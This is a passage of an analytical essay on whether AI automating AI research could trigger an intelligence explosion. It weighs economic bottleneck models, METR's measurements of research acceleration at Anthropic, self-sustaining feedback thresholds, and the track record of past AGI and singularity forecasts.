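To measure capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work lies in tasks of each length, using how long skilled people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. On the best fit, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people. Tadepalli uses the horizon's faster growth since 2023 and attributes 46% of it to software. With software progress alone, the share of work that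 only people can do would shrink by about 69% a year. Capability easily keeps up, because that share needs to shrink by only slightly less than 30% a year.

Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the research staff of the leading companies, which grows about 2.4-fold.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
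|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 (an explosion) | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. The 49% is the share of simulations that pass when the inputs range over the published evidence, and it would change with different ranges. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The central figure for capability is rather generous, because it uses values towards the favourable end for both the lengths of research tasks and how easily those tasks replace each other. The median across the simulations is only 2.01.

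The rate of efficiency progress matters most because the efficiency returns are close to 1 and the evidence about them varies widely. Tadepalli averages four estimates. Used alone, the estimate based on the falling price of running models would give efficiency returns of about 1.36, while the one that counts only improvements that help models of any size would give about 0.1. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs.

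The model leaves out experimental compute and any limit from training compute. If near-frontier experiments are necessary in fixed proportions, research could stall even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold, so omitting experimental compute makes an explosion look more likely. Two other omissions make it look less likely. In the model, AI never takes over all of the research, and if it became better than any person at choosing research directions, that would count only as doing the same task more efficiently.

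### How fast automation has to advance

The economic argument for a human bottleneck is strongest if the share of research that only humans can do stops shrinking. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, a share of 50% allows research to go twice as fast, 25% allows four times and 12.5% allows eight times. As long as the share keeps halving quickly, the limit rises too fast to hold research back. If the share got stuck at 5%, research could go at most twenty times its original pace. That would end any lasting acceleration but still allow a tenfold speedup.

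*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models this problem for both hardware and software, and treats AI as one part of an economy in which progress in one field helps the others. According to Chan and colleagues, its main result is that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite the tasks that are hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow everything else down.

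Tadepalli's figures are the closest thing to such data, but they rest on few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and those 15 determine the central estimate. If the fit starts at tasks of one hour instead, the capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. AI also doesn't master tasks strictly in order of length. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

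*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), compares benchmark results with figures on work inside AI companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply that AI can do tasks 33 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the gap at OpenAI were constant, it would only cause a delay of less than two years at the recent pace, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam found that this gap widened between June and October. If the horizon for real research is growing half as fast as the one for benchmarks, Tadepalli's central estimate for capability falls to about 1.7 and the median of the simulations to about 1. People would then be nearly as serious a bottleneck as efficiency.

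### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam's main argument against an imminent explosion, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), is that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, he calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but not at a runaway pace. He calls for better data and admits that, like earlier forecasters, he could be underestimating AI.

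His most striking evidence, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of token use went with about 7% more experiments. We would expect this if chips for experiments were the bottleneck, because AI systems can write code for more experiments without adding chips to run them on.

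However, the figures fit other explanations. The experiments may have become larger or better chosen, in which case counting them understates the gain. Many of the tokens were probably used for work unrelated to experiments, or for letting models think longer about the same problem. Tokens are also a poor measure of labour, since a model that writes ten times as much doesn't do ten times as much research. The comparison is good evidence that AI activity overstates AI's contribution, but weak evidence of how large that contribution is.

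The most important reply to Naam is that he measures the loop as it is now. The loop gets stronger as AI does more of the research, but not proportionally. If the tasks in research must be done in fixed proportions, automating the first half of the work makes research at most twice as fast, while going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from ten times to a hundred. A loop that is far too weak while people still do much of the work could therefore become strong enough for an explosion rather suddenly. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. So a fivefold or tenfold shortfall in September 2026 is a much stronger reason to doubt an explosion in 2027 than one in the 2030s.

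Patel (2026) replies in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that progress in AI research, like recent progress in mathematics, comes largely from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). AI can also practise AI research thousands of times and check its answers. This is a good reason to expect the human-only tasks to disappear quickly. It is weaker evidence that chips won't hold research back, because many ideas in AI research need an experiment to show whether they work, while a proof needs only thinking and a checker.

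Naam also doubts that huge numbers of AI researchers would help much. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel solved problems faster but helped much less with harder problems, and the gains sometimes stopped. He thinks forecasts of an explosion assume far larger gains than anyone has observed. One impressive counterexample, mentioned in Smith's introduction to the essay, is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit the solution to a large swarm of agents. We can't tell from one success how much the extra agents contributed, but it makes a low limit on what agents can solve together less plausible.

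Naam and his critics disagree less than their conclusions suggest. METR (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others mean only a loop strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Almost nobody now denies that AI helps to improve AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, Lambert (2026) expects AI assistants to make research much easier and bring a year or more of rapid progress, but doesn't expect this to become a runaway process.

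Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR has since reported faster progress inside Anthropic and guesses that AI caused most of the increase. But Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check that part of the reasoning.

### Long training runs

Some steps take time however many researchers are available. Suppose a new model takes three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research a hundred times as fast, the whole cycle falls from six months to just over three, so progress is less than twice as fast. A tenfold speedup would require a cycle of about eighteen days, so the developer would also have to cut training from three months to about seventeen days.

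Developers can get around the delay by using efficiency gains to shorten training. Chan and colleagues suggest another way, improving the same model through post-training. The developer trains the base model once, then repeatedly teaches it new skills, gives it better tools and lets it practise on problems whose answers can be checked. These steps can take days or weeks.

It isn't clear how far post-training can improve a model before developers need a better base model. Reasoning models got large gains from post-training in 2025, which suggests there was a lot of room for improvement, but some of those gains were easy because developers had hardly tried before. Automated researchers could exhaust the remaining gains in a few months and then have to wait for the next long training run. Progress would then come in bursts, and whether it averaged ten times today's pace would depend on the length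 of the pauses between them.

### Slow tests in the real world

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more broadly that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. AI confined to a data centre could therefore improve its own code without becoming superintelligent in general. For that, it would first have to work in hospitals, factories and law firms, which takes years.

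This seems right for many fields. A thousand medical trials can run at the same time, but if patients have to take a drug for a year before its effects are clear, no trial will produce results in a week. And if the design of each trial depends on the results of the last, ten trials take ten years.

The objection is much weaker for AI research itself, because the models being studied are in the data centre. An automated researcher can change how a model learns, train a small version and see the result within hours. AI can also become superhuman without physical experience when the problems are checkable, as mathematics shows. Deployment will also give AI experience faster than a person could gain it, provided the developer can learn from it, because a model used by millions of people meets more cases in a day than a professional does in a career.

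Slow tests are therefore more likely to make an explosion uneven across fields than to prevent one. AI could pull far ahead in software, mathematics and the design of other AI systems while its progress in medicine and management lags years behind. AI progress would still accelerate sharply, but the result would fall short of superintelligence.

Tasks that only humans can do now are also unlikely to hold research back until 2050, because AI has more than twenty years to learn them. A shortage of compute for experiments is more likely to do so. More chips will relieve it, but only as fast as factories can make them, and the one attempt to measure its effect produced two incompatible estimates. If there were enough AI labour for a tenfold speedup, there is perhaps a 55% chance that these bottlenecks would still allow it before 2050. Most of the remaining 45% is the risk of too little compute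 for experiments.

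## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

By late 2026, AI companies and outside researchers had published many figures on what AI contributes to AI research. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends most on how much faster AI improves because AI systems help to improve it. Most of the figures measure something easier, such as how much code AI writes or how well it does on tests. METR came closest to measuring the speedup by spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but it couldn't publish most of its evidence.

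### Lines of code

In mid-2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's software, Tom's Hardware reported. In a securities filing that October, the company put the share for September above 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. In the filing, the company put daily code merged per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level.

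A 45-fold speedup in research is implausible, because it would mean Anthropic now finishes a year's work in about eight days. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. When code takes less effort to write, people also ask for a lot of it that they wouldn't otherwise have written, and some of it is poor. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

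The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, have written nearly all machine code for decades. They gave programmers a large one-time boost in productivity, but a share near 100% doesn't mean that programming keeps getting faster.

Still, writing eight times as much code probably speeds up research somewhat. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if a line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple version of such a model, coding has a weight of one-third in research, so eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice as much research. If half of the new code is worthless, the gain falls to 1.6 times. Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the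 one about quality is the easiest to doubt.

### Surveys and the 26% estimate

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, people reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported about fourfold gains that April, and about twelvefold gains from the company's internal models by the autumn.

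The upward trend is probably real, but the levels deserve little trust. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it showed little, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a more basic objection to the fourfold figure, which is that Anthropic hadn't published the question it asked or how long people spent answering.

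In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of the work in AI research and development Claude was doing. It had its own models rate Claude's role in pieces of this work, from helping a person to leading the work under human supervision. By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

This is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because it covers research as well as coding. But models made the ratings, and they may be poor judges of who had the important idea. That quarter of the work could also be the easiest. If Claude did it instantly and people still had to do the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and that growth is more striking than the level. It could soon extend to the parts of research that matter most, or it could slow down once the routine work runs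 out.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are based on models' performance on tasks rather than people's opinions of their own productivity. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and records which ones it completes. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time each task took people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, the example used on the podcast AXRP (2026), has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, though it may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people that long.

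*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

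The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that error would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

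A more serious problem is that the tasks leave out work that needs judgment. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that their design makes them a poor guide to real work. METR has responded by adding tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure at test design matters for the feedback loop because designing a good test is much closer to choosing a research direction than fixing a bug is.

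Figures from inside companies show a similar gap. In one of Naam's comparisons, an extrapolation from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as the horizon of about twelve minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, since real work contains dead ends and METR's tasks have known solutions. But impossible requests are unlikely to explain all of it, because twelve minutes is so much shorter than a working day.

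Even a perfect measure of the horizon wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research, because the horizon measures what AI can do and would keep growing even if people did all the research. Faster growth doesn't prove there is a feedback loop either. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which were mainly a human invention.

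### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent from 12 August to 29 October at the company, with the equivalent of about 2.5 people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

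METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares AI systems even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each system by finding the values that best explain all the scores. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

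METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The choice of data makes a large difference:

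| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case the company has accelerated less than the main estimate suggests. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

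Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in the spring of 2026, and the increase in size may have raised its scores once without changing the pace of progress afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this explanation fits the public models fairly well but fails once METR adds the unreleased ones. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits. On that reading, Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than 1.9 times.

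METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80% of it, but is substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1.0 to 1.9, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7 times, the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even with its most aggressive settings, their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

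METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. So the speed-up seems to come from people working with AI rather than from AI replacing them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

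Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. The company said that the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

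METR had good reasons to be careful, and its staff saw far more than anyone else outside the company. But the published evidence alone supports a wide range of estimates. If progress actually became 1.4 times as fast and AI caused half of the increase, AI has made progress 1.2 times as fast. If METR's central estimates are right, AI has made it 1.7 times as fast. Either would be a large effect for a technology that had hardly affected the pace two years earlier.

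Anthropic itself was more guarded, saying in a public document in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed this threshold by July. This threshold is separate from the one for self-sustaining acceleration, and crossing it doesn't mean that progress will keep speeding up.

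### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace is a much bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The argument works backwards from the pace of progress to the productivity of researchers. AI improves through both software and training compute, and only software sped up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which is triple its earlier rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

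Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with no extra chips, a company needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra concludes that AI may have multiplied research labour by about ten. The effect is closer to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day. Hiring ten times the staff would achieve less, because people get in each other's way.

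The implied tenfold increase in labour is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but this is weak support because such reports are unreliable. The calculation also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If AI has made overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, the same steps imply 1.4 times the software progress and about twice the labour.

Cotra then supposes that the gains compound. Researchers who work ten times as fast produce better AI sooner, which makes them faster still. Extrapolating this leads to superintelligence within a year, but Cotra calls the extrapolation naive because it requires several things to be true at once.

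METR would have to be right about both the acceleration and its cause. Each new model would have to add at least as much to researchers' productivity as recent ones did, even though coding was probably the easiest part to automate. Lifland and colleagues think the gain per point on the index is rising, which would help. Compute for experiments could not become a worse bottleneck than it is now. Higher scores on well-specified tasks would also have to come with the judgment that models lacked in METR's new tests. Each of these is possible, but if any one fails, what would have taken a year could take several.

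Tom Davidson (2026) is more moderate in *Updates from METR report*. He takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. The assessment does count against the most pessimistic views about how much compute limits progress. For example, with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace of software research, so a tripling would be impossible. But a bottleneck that starts to matter at five or ten times the old pace would be consistent with everything METR saw.

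### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The value of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both are assumed to triple every year, so r is 1. The third number comes from comparing the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. A model gains about 6.5 points when its compute or efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The middle number, the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

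If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the first. The first doubling adds 4.5 points, and each point raises research effort by roughly 15%. Together, these points double the research effort, so the pace holds steady. A larger gain per point would make each doubling faster than the last.

The middle number, a 15% productivity gain per point, is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point, well below 15%.

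People probably overstate their own gains, so the true average may be lower. A twofold gain would work out to only 4.4% a point. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity. But the threshold depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for language models, it would fall to about 8%, and a loop at 9% would exceed it. The calculation helps show what to measure, but it can't show with any confidence which side of the threshold we are on.

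The gain per point has also been rising, which the average doesn't show. If AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive after the first 8 of the 16 points and 4 times as productive after all 16, the gain would be about 5% per point in the first half and 13% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI's use of compute suggests the same. The share of its research compute that went to running coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

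### How the pace can double below the threshold

AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. These findings are compatible because even a weak loop amplifies the growth that people and chips provide.

Suppose the loop has 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, which is the ratio of 9 to 15. If new staff and chips improve software by 1%, the better AI adds another 0.6%, that improvement adds 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Software then improves two and a half times as fast as it would without the loop, as long as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rate. If they stopped growing, progress would slow, because each improvement would lead to a smaller one.

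| Strength of the loop, relative to the threshold | Eventual pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 60% | 2.5× |
| 80% | 5× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 100% or more | Keeps rising |

A loop at around 60% would explain METR's result well, because overall progress doubles only if software improves two and a half to three times as fast. Other explanations are possible because the full effect takes time to build up. A pace that has just doubled could be close to its final level if the loop is weak, or at an early stage if the loop has already passed the threshold.

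The table also shows that a tenfold speedup doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. If the loop were at 90% of the threshold for sustaining itself, growing inputs would eventually produce the speedup. But the loop would have to stay that strong, and hiring and chip purchases would have to keep growing quickly, which becomes much harder in the 2030s.

### Whether discoveries come faster

If AI speeds up research, public discoveries should come faster. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected every public data series on discoveries that they could find and looked for a change around January 2026.

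The clearest change was in software security. Developers of the data-transfer tool cURL disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Not all of these vulnerabilities were important, and the number that attackers exploited grew much more slowly. Still, the increase is too large and widespread to be due to chance.

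Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but the acceleration was harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, though that is a poor measure of their value. Mathematicians had used AI to settle three problems from well-known lists, but the total number of such problems was too small to establish a trend. The study came out in August, and the proofs that followed in the autumn make the acceleration much harder to doubt.

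Optimisation matters most for the feedback loop because it includes making AI itself more efficient. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven optimisation series. AI's five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, which wasn't unusual by past standards. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and AI's one recorded contribution made it 0.6% faster. The exponent of matrix multiplication, another of the seven, had barely moved since 1990. In October, after their review, OpenAI's proof lowered it by more than it had fallen in the previous thirty-five years.

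Cunningham and Rush call the optimisation result somewhat puzzling and suggest several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to win a speedrun. AI may be better at some kinds of problem than others. Companies may keep their best discoveries secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public models help with building leading language models. The gains companies have announced are useful but modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped make OpenAI's models generate text over 15% more efficiently.

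These findings are compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic, since a company with secret methods and enormous compute could accelerate even if volunteers do not. But they are a reason for caution, because anyone can check the public series, and those closest to AI research changed the least.

### What crossing the threshold would look like

The clearest sign that the loop has passed the threshold would be a curve that keeps getting steeper. On METR's graph, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. If the loop is below the threshold, the slope should settle at a higher level. If the loop has passed it, the yearly gain might grow from 29 points to 45 and then to 80, without the company buying chips or hiring people any faster.

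A slowdown in hardware would be an even better test. If a shortage of memory or money held a company's compute flat for a year and its software still improved faster every quarter, growing inputs couldn't explain the acceleration. In a company below the threshold, progress would start to slow within months. Spending is likely to slow in the early 2030s, which may provide this test.

The gain per index point should also rise above the threshold and stay there. A company could measure this gain by randomly assigning teams an older or a newer model and comparing how much progress they make with the same chips. For the role of compute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide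 their research budgets, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

Lines of code, tokens and the number of agents would be misleading signs, because all three could rise a hundredfold while experiments hold research back. An index based on benchmarks could flatten during an intelligence explosion, because further improvement stops registering as models approach perfect scores. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to that point.

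The evidence would probably also come late. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the recent acceleration, and its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At ten times the old pace, a decade of progress would take one year, and much of it could happen before the scores showed a clear curve.

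## Forecasts of when it could happen, and how earlier forecasts did

Most published dates for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "the singularity" are not dates for an intelligence explosion. Forecasters often confuse human-level AI, the full automation of AI research, and superintelligence. An explosion could begin once AI does all or nearly all AI research, which might happen before AI reaches human level. If the explosion went far enough, it would produce superintelligence.

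The gaps between these events are as uncertain as the dates. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Two people who both expect human-level AI in 2035 could therefore disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

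### Early predictions

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. The same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both forecasts were wrong, and neither man had a measured trend to base his forecast on.

Later forecasters relied on the growth of computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers reached it around 2000, and a $700 graphics card did in 2017. Hardware improved faster than he expected, but no computer in 2010 had anything like human intelligence. In 1999 he expected robots to reason as well as people by about 2040.

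Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived by 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

The best-known date is Ray Kurzweil's 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and that by 2045 the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He extended exponential trends, above all in how much computing a dollar buys, so his date is mostly a forecast of how much computing people will build. It doesn't depend on AI research speeding itself up. Paul Allen objected to this date on the grounds that software wouldn't keep up.

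Sceptics have made large mistakes too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. We would expect this pattern if people were choosing dates soon enough to interest others but too distant for them to be embarrassed if they were wrong.

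### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys, which question researchers who publish at the top AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents and asked almost the same questions as the earlier rounds. The table shows when the median answer reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | What they had to date | 50% chance by |
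|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |

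The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the researchers put the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. Perhaps people think of judges and nurses when asked about occupations, and of benchmarks when asked about tasks. The change of wording moved the median far more than the thirteen years it fell between 2022 and 2023.

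Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who had to give the chance by certain years tended to give later dates than those who had to name the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, both of which involve judgment calls.

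Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, though the response rate in another large survey was just 4%. AI Impacts tried to reduce the resulting bias, but people who expect a lot from AI may still be more willing to answer questions about it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives another reason to doubt these surveys. It reports that when people who had answered in 2016 were asked again in 2019, the group's forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, despite three years of rapid progress.

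AI Impacts also asked about an explosion directly, by showing respondents an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 54% gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. But when asked how soon machines would be vastly better than people at every profession once human-level AI existed, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. The two questions describe different events, but people seem to find a rapid feedback loop more plausible when they have just read an argument for it.

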